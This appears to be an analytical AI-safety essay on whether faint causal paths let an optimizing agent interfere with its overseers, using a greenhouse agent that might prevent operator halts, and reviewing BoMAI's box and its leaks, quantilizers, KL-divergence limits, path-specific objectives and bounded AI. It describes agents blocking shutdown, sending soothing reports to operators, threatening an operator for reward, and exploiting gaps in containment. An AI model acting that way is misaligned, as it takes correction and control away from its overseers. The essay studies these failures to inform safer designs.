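Yudkowsky's article *Low impact* gives reasons to doubt that a designer could simply block each outside route in turn. It discusses the related problem of building an agent that completes a task with as few side effects as possible. One idea is to penalize the agent for every variable it affects, but every action affects everything in its future to some extent. Even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert a tiny force on atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If any effect counts, every action receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences what the agent does.

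Early in its development, an agent may have a crude model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, and the penalty then works as intended. Later it may learn that its actions affect everything. *Low impact* warns that such an agent could be safe in training and unsafe in use, and that the change might come only once it was too intelligent for people to shut it down. The article also predicts that imperfect restrictions will fail under strong optimization. If a rule blocks the agent's best plan, the next best may be a similar plan that the rule doesn't cover, and a capable agent has more plans available than its designers can imagine or check.

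Much of this also applies to local goals. A weak agent's model of the greenhouse may contain no connection between its watering schedule and the operators' decisions. A stronger agent may learn that the operators check the water bill before deciding whether to visit. Tests on the weak agent would not reveal what the stronger one will do, because the weak agent's model does not include that connection.

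Still, an agent can use an influence only if it can predict the effects. A thumb twitch may change next year's weather, but to benefit from that, an agent would have to know which twitch leads to which weather. Physics more or less guarantees faint paths everywhere, but most of them are useless to any agent that cannot predict where they lead. "Any open path" should therefore mean any path whose effects the agent can predict well enough to use. A more capable agent can presumably use more paths, but never all of them.

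*Minimality principle*, another short article on safe design, suggests keeping most of an agent's routine searches within a single domain. Searches across every domain for strategies would be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission. This would make the agent less likely to discover a leak, though it would not remove any.

### What a causal path proves

The graphical tests for incentives, which depend only on whether a path exists, do not prove that an agent will use every open path. Everitt and colleagues show that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if it contains a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility, and they prove a similar result for value of control. A diagram does not specify the probabilities, and it admits an incentive if at least one way of filling them in produces that incentive.

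Each result has two halves, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the path is missing, there is no incentive, whatever the functions and probabilities are. This is easy to prove for the instrumental control incentive. If no chain leads from the decision to X, the decision cannot change X. If no chain leads from X to the utility, changing X cannot change the utility. Either way, the agent cannot gain or lose anything through X. Completeness means that if the path is present, some choice of functions and probabilities produces an incentive. For example, let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and let the utility equal the last value. The agent then gets more utility by choosing 1, because that value is copied along the path to the utility.

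Other details could produce a negligible incentive or none. The greenhouse diagram has an arrow from the halt to the score whether halts occur in one season in a hundred or one in a billion, so the criteria cannot settle whether a weak path matters. Designers who remove a path completely can rely on soundness, but completeness gives everyone else only a reason to look at the numbers.

Even with the numbers filled in, an incentive in this sense does not mean that the agent will interfere. When the time spent preventing halts lowers the greenhouse score by 2 points, the best policy is to leave the operators alone, for an expected score of 94.2. If we kept that policy but let halts occur as they would have if the agent had written its reports, the score would be 95. Because the scores differ, the agent by definition has an instrumental control incentive on halts, even though it scores better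 by not acting on it. The definition covers only the effect of the halts on the score, not the time that the reports would take from the plants.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that such an analysis allows imperfect predictions, on the assumption that an agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. That may be a modest assumption for a strong path, but for a path worth a fraction of a point, it is most of what the argument needs to establish.

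### An attempt to close the path

If a strong optimizer might use even a faint path, the safest response is to leave no path open. The most thorough attempt to do this is BoMAI, the boxed agent that optimizes only for the rewards of its current episode. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the first version, and the 2021 paper extends it.

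In the causal graph of this design, the room and the outside world influence each other only between episodes, so no chain of arrows leads from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. Because the graphical criterion is sound, BoMAI has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world.

That conclusion concerns the real world, while BoMAI plans with beliefs it has to learn. It considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards, and plans with the one most probable given its experience. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of episodes shrinks towards zero and that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. So its lack of ambition would not come from a lack of ability.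 They also say that nobody could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

The BoMAI design restricts how the programs use memory so that the agent will treat the path as closed. During an episode, a program can store information only in a limited workspace. Between episodes, it has unlimited space but cannot output any rewards. A program that tracks how the outside world changes during an episode must use the limited workspace, while one that treats the outside world as frozen can compute those changes after the episode ends. The prior, which sets how probable each program is before any evidence, penalizes workspace use by multiplying a program's weight by a number β between 0 and 1 for each additional cell.

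The two versions of the paper measure workspace differently. The 2019 version counted only the length of the tape the program could write on. Cohen and colleagues later included the program's internal states in the measure, because doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell of tape.

The safety theorem concerns world-models that they call benign. Roughly, a model is benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something in the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The eventual-benignity theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI at some point starts using only benign models, and never stops, approaches 1. The proof combines three facts:

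- BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes very accurate about what happens under its own behaviour.
- With a small enough β, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate one, except with a small probability.
- Any accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

If all three hold, the chosen model must be benign. The first two follow mathematically, provided that the true environment is among the programs BoMAI considers and nobody has tampered with the computer. The third is the Space Requirements Assumption, based on the idea that modelling the room and the outside world together takes more memory than modelling the room alone. It replaced two earlier assumptions, according to Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*.

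The evidence for this assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. For each of ten standard test problems for learning agents, they found the smallest neural network that had performed better than the median entry. Problems with more variables generally needed wider networks, from a width of 8 for one with 3 variables to 1,600 for one with 24, though another with 24 variables needed only 400. A closer test would compare a problem with a larger problem that contains it, but they found no such data.

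### If the room leaks a little

The proof assumes a closed room, so someone has to build one. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box with a metal cage around it to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If air enters either vacuum without authorization, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

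Even this design can still leak sound, because something solid has to hold the glass box up and sound can travel through it. The design would cancel most of the vibration and mask the rest with noise, so that the operator can send at most a chosen number of bits outside during an episode. The paper also considers an operator who signals by moving around to block neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years.

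A limit in bits restricts how many different messages can get out, but not how valuable a message can be. One bit is enough for a yes-or-no signal. Its value to BoMAI would depend on how people outside responded, and on whether the effects could reach the room before the episode ended. In practice the walls would make that very difficult, but the theorem assumes a closed room, so it doesn't cover one that leaks even a few bits.

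The theorem no longer applies if outside events that BoMAI can influence change its rewards, even slightly, within the same episode. A perfectly accurate model then has to include that influence, so it is not benign. Since the model cannot use more memory than itself, the Space Requirements Assumption is false.

The memory penalty would lead BoMAI to ignore a faint leak only for a time. Suppose β is 1/1,024, so that a model needs 10 more bits of evidence for each additional cell (one bit doubles the odds), and that modelling the leak takes 100 more cells. The model that includes the leak then starts 1,000 bits behind. If it predicts BoMAI's experience better by only 0.001 bits per episode, it catches up after about a million episodes. A smaller β or a fainter leak would delay this but not prevent it, as long as the leak keeps showing up in the data. If the leak never operates under BoMAI's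 normal behaviour, the evidence favours neither model, and the penalty can keep the smaller one ahead permanently. A weak path that is always open may therefore be harder to hide from this kind of learner than a rare one.

The agent could also be dangerous before it has learned that the path is closed. The theorem describes only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, because the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly, long before BoMAI knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about the order in which an agent learns things, and the causal graph provides no evidence for or against it.

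The outside world can affect what happens in the room through the operator's memories and attachments, as well as through sound carried by the support. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once the door opens. They also doubt that threatening a catastrophe would be BoMAI's most credible option. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the operator's judgement rather than on the room's walls.

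### Noise, effort and imperfect maximizers

The argument so far assumes an agent that can tell 94.9 from 94.2 and cares about the difference. Real agents work with estimates, whose errors may be much larger than the gain from a faint leak.

Noise in the results is a serious obstacle for an agent that learns only by trial and error. Suppose it compares seasons in which it prevents halts with seasons in which it doesn't, and nothing else affects the score. It would need about 400 seasons without prevention to distinguish a true difference of 0.8 points from chance by two standard errors. If halts occurred in one season in 100,000, it would need about 400,000. An agent that can read the manual for the stop button needs no trials. Noise therefore gives much less protection against an agent that reasons about how the world works than against one that only counts successes.

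Noise in an agent's estimates makes its choices more random, but doesn't make it leave the outside world alone. Suppose the agent compares two plans, one of which interferes with the operators and is actually better by 0.7 points, and its estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 5 points, the agent picks the interfering plan about 54% of the time. With an error of 0.5 points, it does so 84% of the time, and with 0.1 points, practically 100%. Noise would make interference rare only if few of the plans under consideration involved it. Better estimates remove this randomness, and we expect a more capable agent to have better estimates.

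Exact ties cause a similar problem, because BoMAI's algorithm chooses arbitrarily among plans with the same expected reward. Even an agent with a perfectly sealed domain might therefore pick a plan that interferes with the outside world, if interfering doesn't reduce its expected reward. If acting outside slightly reduced the expected reward, the agent would choose a plan that doesn't interfere. It would also ignore any leak that would gain it less than this reduction, which suggests that designers should consider the size of the reduction as carefully as the leak.

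If the time and computing power an agent uses are deducted from its score, it may sensibly stop looking for a way to gain a tenth of a point. But the search is likely to take less effort as the agent becomes more capable, so this deterrent would weaken.

The most fundamental objection is that real agents need not be exact maximizers. *Mild optimization*, an article on the reference site Arbital, describes a machine that paints one car pink when asked to and then stops, with no drive to perfect "the twentieth decimal place" of its score. Step 1 of the argument fails for such a machine, and a leak worth 0.0001 points would not affect what it does. But this is a machine that designers would like to build, and an agent does not become mild merely by being imperfect. A chess program that sometimes misjudges a position still chooses every move to win. A weak path is safe for this reason only if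 someone designs the agent to ignore tiny gains, for example by building a quantilizer, which picks at random from its better plans instead of always taking the best.

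## The case for limiting the agent instead of the path

An exact maximizer takes any net gain, however small, so a weak causal leak arguably gives a margin of safety only if something in the agent makes it pass up small gains. Designers could limit how hard the agent selects among plans, penalize it for outside effects, leave some gains out of its score, or restrict what it can think about.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

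Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human growers would produce, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative weights. With q = 1, it imitates the growers, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only plans a grower might conceivably choose.

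Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the main guarantee. The plans in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, and the quantilizer must scale their probabilities up until they sum to 1, which means dividing each by q. Every other plan gets a probability of 0. (A plan that straddles the cut gets something in between.) So for a plan with base probability p,

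chance that the quantilizer picks the plan ≤ p / q.

The same limit applies to a group of plans with total probability p. Suppose one grower in a million would lock the operators out of the greenhouse. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so with probability at most 1 in 10,000. If q is one in a million, there is no protection, because the lockout could be the only plan left in the top fraction.

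This limit holds even if nobody recognizes the lockout as dangerous. If no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the average of any nonnegative cost also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs within this limit.

Below the p/q limit, how often the quantilizer prevents halts also depends on the strength of the leak. Suppose the expected scores of the growers' plans are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and that preventing halts adds 0.8 points to any plan. With q = 0.01, a plan needs about 81.6 points to be in the top 1%. About 1.5% of the plans that prevent halts reach that score, compared with 1% of all plans, so the quantilizer prevents halts only about 1.5 times as often as the growers would. If preventing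 halts added 25 points, nearly all such plans would reach it, and the quantilizer would choose them almost 100 times as often as the growers would.

A designer who chooses q = 0.01 for safety gives up about 11 points, because the top 1% of the growers' plans score about 83 on average, while the top millionth score about 95.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on its base distribution. If growers routinely send soothing reports to the operators, the quantilizer may too. But the base distribution can also help answer a common objection to agents that settle for "good enough", that they might simply build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if it is very unlikely under the base distribution.

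Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One possible reason is that if the agent quantilizes each decision separately, every decision can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by another 1/q. With q = 0.01, a sequence that growers would follow one time in a million could have a probability of 1% after two decisions, and after three its probability would no longer be limited. To avoid this, the agent would have to choose one plan for the whole season, which would make it slower to react to surprises.

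Carey also considers the case where the growers' plans do some good that the score leaves out, such as keeping the operators well informed, and this good offsets some unmeasured harm. The growers' average then looks acceptable, but a quantilizer might select the harmful plans and drop the helpful ones. Carey proves that if the unmeasured benefits can be arbitrarily large but the unmeasured harms are limited, either imitation or maximizing offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. If both can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer has no performance guarantee, but plain imitation still does.

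The experiments are mildly encouraging. Carey gave agents misleading scores in three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, quantilizers that learned from human play did better than score-maximizing agents on the designers' real measure. They clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

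### Limits on average divergence

Developers of language models commonly use a looser restraint, which limits or penalizes the trained model's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base model. This divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of choosing a plan and the base distribution's probability, averaged over the agent's own choices and measured in nats.

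Suppose the divergence is at most k nats. Let x be the agent's probability of choosing a plan that has base probability p. Sorting all plans into "this one" and "the rest" can only reduce the divergence, so

k ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

Expand the logarithms. The terms x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) are never below −ln 2, and the term with ln(1 − p) never reduces the total. What remains is k ≥ x ln(1/p) − ln 2, and therefore

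x ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-million plan and a limit of 1 nat, the bound is about 12%. Solving the first inequality numerically gives the true maximum, about 9.5%. Guaranteeing the 1 in 10,000 bound that a quantilizer achieves with q = 0.01 would require a limit of about 0.00036 nats, which would permit almost no change in behaviour.

The quantilizer diverges much further than that, by ln(1/q) nats. The table compares its guarantee for a one-in-a-million plan with the bound for any agent that has the same divergence.

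| Quantilizer's fraction q | Divergence in nats | Highest chance for the quantilizer | Bound for any agent with this divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 22% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| One in a million | 13.8 | No limit | No limit |

The difference arises because KL divergence is an average, so an agent limited by it can behave normally most of the time and use its whole allowance on one rare plan. A quantilizer cannot raise the probability of any plan by more than a factor of 1/q. In the greenhouse example, an agent that uses 4.6 nats optimally averages about 85 points, only 2 more than the quantilizer, but has a much weaker guarantee.

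But these are worst cases. An agent would spend its allowance on the lockout only if the lockout gained enough, so the strength of the leak matters here as well. Suppose the agent maximizes its expected score minus λ points per nat of divergence. The best policy then multiplies each plan's base probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If plans that prevent halts are otherwise as good as the rest, a gain of 0.8 points multiplies the odds of choosing one by e^(0.8/λ). For plans with a total base probability of one in a million, this gives:

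| Penalty λ, in points per nat | Chance of preventing halts, gain of 0.8 | Chance of preventing halts, gain of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 55 in a million |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.3% |

With λ = 0.05, halving the strength of the leak reduces the chance from 90% to 0.3%. A maximizer lacks this graded margin, which disappears as λ approaches zero. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, proves a general bound of this kind. If only rare outcomes earn a reward, the best policy differs from the base policy by at most (e^(R/λ) − 1) × p in total variation distance, where R is the largest reward and p is the base policy's probability of earning any reward. This limit is a drawback for *SAGE*, because the penalty makes it hard to train a model to do things the base model rarely does.

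The margin depends on the gain being limited. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy tails, meaning that extremely high values are rare but not rare enough for their size. It proves that an agent can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, by producing an outcome of size x about 1/x of the time. A greenhouse score capped at 100 rules this out. The two language reward models tested in the paper also appeared to have light tails. For one, choosing an unusually high-scoring text 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026.

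A harder problem is that designers rarely know the base probabilities, so they train a model to imitate people and measure the agent's divergence from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, especially simple ones. They prove that, for an idealized imitator, an agent can wait for a simple unprecedented event and then follow a nearly optimal policy while diverging only modestly from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on how simple the event and the goal are, regardless of how safely the people behave.

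Another experiment tested for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher who earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive, and Mixtral served as both the student and the base policy. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the agent could diverge from the base policy by up to 20 nats over a whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, which usually made the student say nothing too. Much of the divergence came in the first few exchanges, and continued silence added little after that. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the base policy's teaching to the agent's about 89% of the time.

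Quantilizers have the same weakness. If growers would lock the operators out one time in a million but the imitator estimates one in a thousand, the limit on the chance of a lockout at q = 0.01 rises from 1 in 10,000 to 10%. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. This would restore the guarantee with high probability, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system can achieve. In their experiments, even an ordinary penalty was hard to set. At low values, the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a rewarding enough strategy, and at high values the agent never learned anything.

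A limit also applies only where the divergence is measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that an average divergence of k nats limits the change in the rate of unsafe answers to √(k/2), but only for the prompts on which k was measured. The models it studied had a small divergence in their training format, but this placed no limit on how they behaved in plain chat.

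### Charging for outside effects

A designer can instead subtract points whenever the agent affects the outside world. The penalty has to exceed the attainable gain. If the greenhouse agent can gain 0.4 points by influencing the operators, a penalty of 0.5 is enough for now. A penalty above 0.8, the whole stake, is enough however much influence the agent acquires. Knowing the size of a leak therefore helps the designer set the penalty, because a smaller stake needs a smaller penalty.

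*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a simple example in which an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but the agent can take it only by pushing someone standing on the path into the river. Pushing earns the agent 9 more than the long way, so a penalty of 11 stops it.

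Outside effects are hard to measure. A penalty scaled to the size of an effect may be too small to deter a brief message that persuades the operators to ignore every alarm. The measure also has to detect every outside route that would help the agent. If it detects only one outside act in ten, the penalty must exceed 8 points to outweigh a gain of 0.8. But the measure must not be so sensitive that it penalizes every plan equally.

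A commenter on the forum post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* suggested penalizing the mutual information between an AI system and distant parts of its environment, meaning how much can be learned about one by observing the other. This might discourage an agent from gathering resources, but it could miss cases where the agent controls an outcome completely. For example, if the agent prevents every halt, the outcome never varies and so has no mutual information with anything.

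The penalty's comparison point also matters. If the penalty applies to any departure from the operators' usual behaviour, and the agent's work accidentally makes a halt more likely, the agent has a reason to interfere with the operators to restore that behaviour.

Penalties also discourage useful outside effects. With a flat penalty of 1 point, the agent would not call an electrician about a fault that lowers the crop score by 0.9 points, or warn a neighbour about a disease that could spread. Exempting such acts would help, but every exemption gives the agent something to exploit.

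### Leaving some gains out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to avoid setting a price at all. They would let the agent benefit from the effects of its actions along approved causal paths and ignore effects that pass through a protected variable, which they call delicate state. When the agent considers a plan, the objective fills in the protected variable with the values it would have had under some default action:

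counted utility of a plan = utility of the plan, with the protected variable as it would be under the default.

Suppose halts are the protected variable, and the greenhouse agent can prevent all of them by writing reports that lower its undisturbed score from 95 to 94.9. The reports would raise its real expected score from 94.2 to 94.9. But the objective counts a halt in 1% of seasons whether or not the agent writes the reports, so they lower the counted score to 94.1, and the agent doesn't write them. If halts happened in 20% of seasons, the reports would raise the real expected score by 15.9 points but still lower the counted score, from 79 to 78.9, so the stronger path wouldn't change the agent's choice.

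The agent can still respond to outside events that it did not try to cause. In the ice-cream example, it takes the long way while the person is on the path. If the person falls into the river without the agent trying to cause it, the agent takes the short way.

This approach requires the designers to draw the right causal diagram, mark every variable that needs protection, and predict the value each would take by default. If they protect halts but forget the electricity supply, the agent still has a reason to interfere with the supply. Farquhar and colleagues also explain that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects used in the objective, because no real season combines the crop from one plan with the halts that would have followed another. They compute these combinations in simulation, which requires a model good enough to trust.

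They also assume that the protected variable is stable, meaning an agent is unlikely to harm it much by accident. They tested this in a simulation where a system recommends articles and users grow more interested in the topics they see. Protecting users' preferences slowed the change in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random.

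*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later proved that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains the chain of arrows required for an instrumental control incentive. An objective that removes this chain therefore prevents the agent from intending the outcome, but it does not prevent side effects.

The agent can become much less useful. The ice-cream agent earns 1 instead of 10. The greenhouse agent would get no credit for avoiding halts legitimately, such as by repairing a faulty valve that the operators would otherwise have to shut everything down to fix.

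### Thinking only about one cube of space

Other proposals would restrict the agent's reasoning. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested having an AI system think only about the physical state of one small volume of space, such as a particular five cubic feet. He thought this could remove most of the risk of large outside effects without anyone having to define which effects people care about. He did not know what research would make it possible, since it requires controlling a system's thoughts as well as its outputs.

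The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a system that ignores the rest of the world still changes it. If such a system built nanotechnology inside a one-metre cube, it might release as much waste heat into its surroundings as a nuclear weapon.

Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening if the system were as intelligent as physically possible, but he had in mind one that was only weakly superhuman. It would do a lot of reasoning at the level of a good software engineer, with short, infrequent bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. It would also need the goal of building the particular machine its designers needed. People could put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon, seal it as well as they could, and watch for toxic waste.

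Bensinger argued mainly that waste heat does not try to escape notice. Engineers can often anticipate and contain a by-product, but a plan that an intelligent system has designed to get around them is much harder to contain. He therefore considered a system that cares only about the cube but thinks about the wider world "vastly scarier" than one that never thinks about it. To satisfy him, an agent with a local goal would also need to be unaware of the leaks, or at least never reason about them.

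Wentworth's objection still limits what this can achieve. A commenter on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* listed three rules for a local system: avoid affecting, reasoning about, or optimizing anything outside a chosen region of space and time. The commenter pointed out that these rules conflict, because a system cannot avoid accidental effects outside the region without reasoning about what is there. A greenhouse agent that knows nothing about the village cannot know that its drains run into the village well. The commenter suggested choosing problems where the conflict doesn't arise and having the system stop with an informative error where it does. The commenter expected that a system following these and similar rules probably would not do anything directly useful at first.

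People, rather than the system, could reason about effects outside the cube, as Bensinger's monitoring implies. This is feasible for heat and chemicals in a small sealed space, but people are less likely to anticipate everything that comes out of the cube as the process inside becomes more powerful. His proposal therefore depends as much on keeping the system only weakly superhuman as on keeping its attention local.

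### Limiting what the agent can do

Mateusz's forum post *Bounded AI might be viable*, from the research organization Convergence Analysis, proposes a broader plan for limiting capabilities. A bounded AI system would be very capable at its task but designed to be weak in the skills it would need to cause harm elsewhere. Its designers would specify how large its effects could be, inside and outside its domain, and how reliably people could interrupt them. The limits would usually be stricter outside the domain, where people have less control.

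A laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells, for example, would need to understand the scientific literature and run experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. Likewise, a greenhouse agent that could not model human psychology would struggle to write a soothing report, but it would probably also struggle to understand what the operators wanted. Mateusz also accepts that the approach rules out high-risk fields that people understand poorly, including automating AI safety research as a whole, though it might help with some well-understood parts of that research.

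It is uncertain whether the skills can be separated. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can be very valuable. Mateusz also relied on the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level questions but played tic-tac-toe badly. Language models have become far more capable since then, so those gaps are weak evidence for a lasting separation. The post expresses doubt that they would last and raises the question of whether the desired combination of strengths and weaknesses exists at all. It adds that a sufficiently intelligent system might hide its reasoning from the people who are supposed to interrupt it.

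One commenter asked how the plan differed from existing work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. Mateusz answered that bounded systems would be too weak to need full corrigibility. The commenter also doubted that valuable bounded systems would persuade everyone to stop there, because others would eventually build something more powerful even if the leading laboratories agreed. Mateusz replied that the kinds of AI available might change how people see the risks and benefits, but did not claim that this would be easy. According to the post, any rule that keeps AI systems from acting independently faces a similar danger, because independent systems are often more useful and the people who run them therefore have a reason to bend the rule.

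## Whether measured path strength caps what an agent can gain

The cap on the stake is ε times the range of scores, where ε is the furthest that the agent's favourite outside setting can move the distribution of the score. People who rely on weak paths and people who distrust them can both accept this formula, but they disagree about how to find ε. An engineer usually measures how much a leak affects the domain while everything runs normally, and a small effect seems to imply a small ε. But an agent that gains control of the outside variable can choose settings that don't occur in normal operation, so the cap needs an ε that holds for every setting the agent could bring about, under every plan it could follow.

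### Measures of causal strength

*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) defines the strength of a causal arrow as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all the variables before the arrow is cut and their joint distribution afterwards. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means giving Y random inputs that follow X's distribution but are independent of X's actual value. In one of the paper's examples, X is a patient's decision to get a vaccine and Y is infection. Cutting the arrow then means giving the same number of doses to people at random, whatever their age or wishes.

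If X is the only cause of Y in the diagram, this strength equals the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. Now suppose that an outside switch is on in one season in 100,000, and that a variable inside the domain always copies its position. The strength of that link is

0.00001 × log2(100,000) + 0.99999 × log2(1/0.99999) ≈ 0.00018 bits.

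This measure puts the link's strength near zero, even though anyone who can move the switch controls the inside variable completely. Channel capacity accounts for that control because it is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs could produce. Someone who turned the switch on in half of all seasons would raise the mutual information to 1 bit, more than 5,000 times the default strength.

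Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as the factual influence of X and capacity as its potential influence. They prefer mutual information because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. That is sensible for their purpose, which includes deciding which weak arrows a diagram can leave out, but a safety cap has to cover the potential influence.

Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrate the same gap with a lottery. Winning greatly increases what a person spends, but so few people win that the mutual information between the lottery and spending is close to zero. An older statistical measure, the average causal effect, is the difference between average spending with a win and without one, so it doesn't depend on how rare wins are. For the switch, it is the chance that the inside variable is on when someone forces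 the switch on, minus the chance that it is on when someone forces the switch off. This difference is 1, the highest possible value.

Schamberg and colleagues also measure the "specific" effect of a single setting of X. They compare the distribution of Y when someone forces X to that setting with the distribution when X varies naturally. Forcing the switch on has an effect of 16.6 bits, and forcing it off has an effect of about 0.000014 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each position occurs naturally, is again 0.00018 bits.

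| Measure | What it compares | Value for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | Normal operation with the arrow intact and with it cut | 0.00018 bits |
| Average causal effect | Switch forced on and switch forced off | 1 (the maximum) |
| Specific effect of "on" | Switch forced on and normal operation | 16.6 bits |
| Capacity | No comparison; the most information the switch could carry | 1 bit |

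The right figure depends on the question. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. The driver could steal it, and in that sense has a large influence on the bank's revenue. But an economist explaining the revenue would leave the driver out unless such thefts happened with significant probability. The paper accepts both senses of influence and studies the economist's. Someone deciding how far to trust the driver needs the first sense, which covers what the driver could do.

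The average causal effect can miss a leak altogether, so it is not a reliable basis for a cap, even though rarity does not shrink it. Suppose a greenhouse lamp has one switch indoors and one outdoors, and lights only when exactly one of them is up. If the indoor switch is up half the time at random, the lamp is on half the time whether the outdoor switch is up or down. The outdoor switch then has an average causal effect of zero, and its capacity, calculated without regard to the indoor switch, is also zero. Janzing and colleagues reject the average causal effect because of cases like this one, and their own measure, which takes the indoor switch into account, gives the outdoor switch a strength of 1 bit. An agent that could see the indoor switch could control the lamp perfectly with the outdoor one, so a cap based on capacity has to allow for everything the agent can observe.

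### Preventing and causing rare events

As the neighbour's lamps showed, rarity limits what an agent can gain by preventing an event, but not what it can gain by causing one. In general, suppose an event happens with probability p by default, and that for a given plan the agent scores a when it happens and b when it doesn't. The average score is b + p × (a − b). With full control, the agent would choose whichever case it preferred:

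- If the event is bad for the agent, preventing it gains p × (b − a).
- If the event is good for the agent, causing it every time gains (1 − p) × (a − b).

Halts are the first kind of event, and preventing them gains 0.8 points. For the second kind, suppose the agent's utility is the score a computer records at the end of the season. Once in 100,000 seasons, an accidental override makes the computer record 100 instead of 95, which adds 0.00005 points on average. An agent that could trigger the override every season would gain 5 points, 100,000 times as much.

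| Default probability of the event | Gain from preventing a loss of 80 points | Gain from causing a rise of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 4.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0008 | 5.00 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000008 | 5.00 |

Making an event rarer leaves an agent almost no reason to prevent it and slightly more reason to cause it. To cap the agent's stake, we therefore need to know how often the outside variable already takes the setting the agent would choose. Knowing how seldom the path operates helps only if the agent would like it to operate even less. Halts are close to the ideal case, because 99% of seasons already go the way the agent wants.

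Even the limit on prevention holds only while the default stays the same. Operators presumably halt an agent more often once they distrust it. If they halted the greenhouse agent in 20% of seasons, the stake would rise from 0.8 to 16 points, so the agent would have the most reason to block correction when the operators most wanted to correct it. Measuring the halt rate over several calm years does not protect against this.

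### From bits to points

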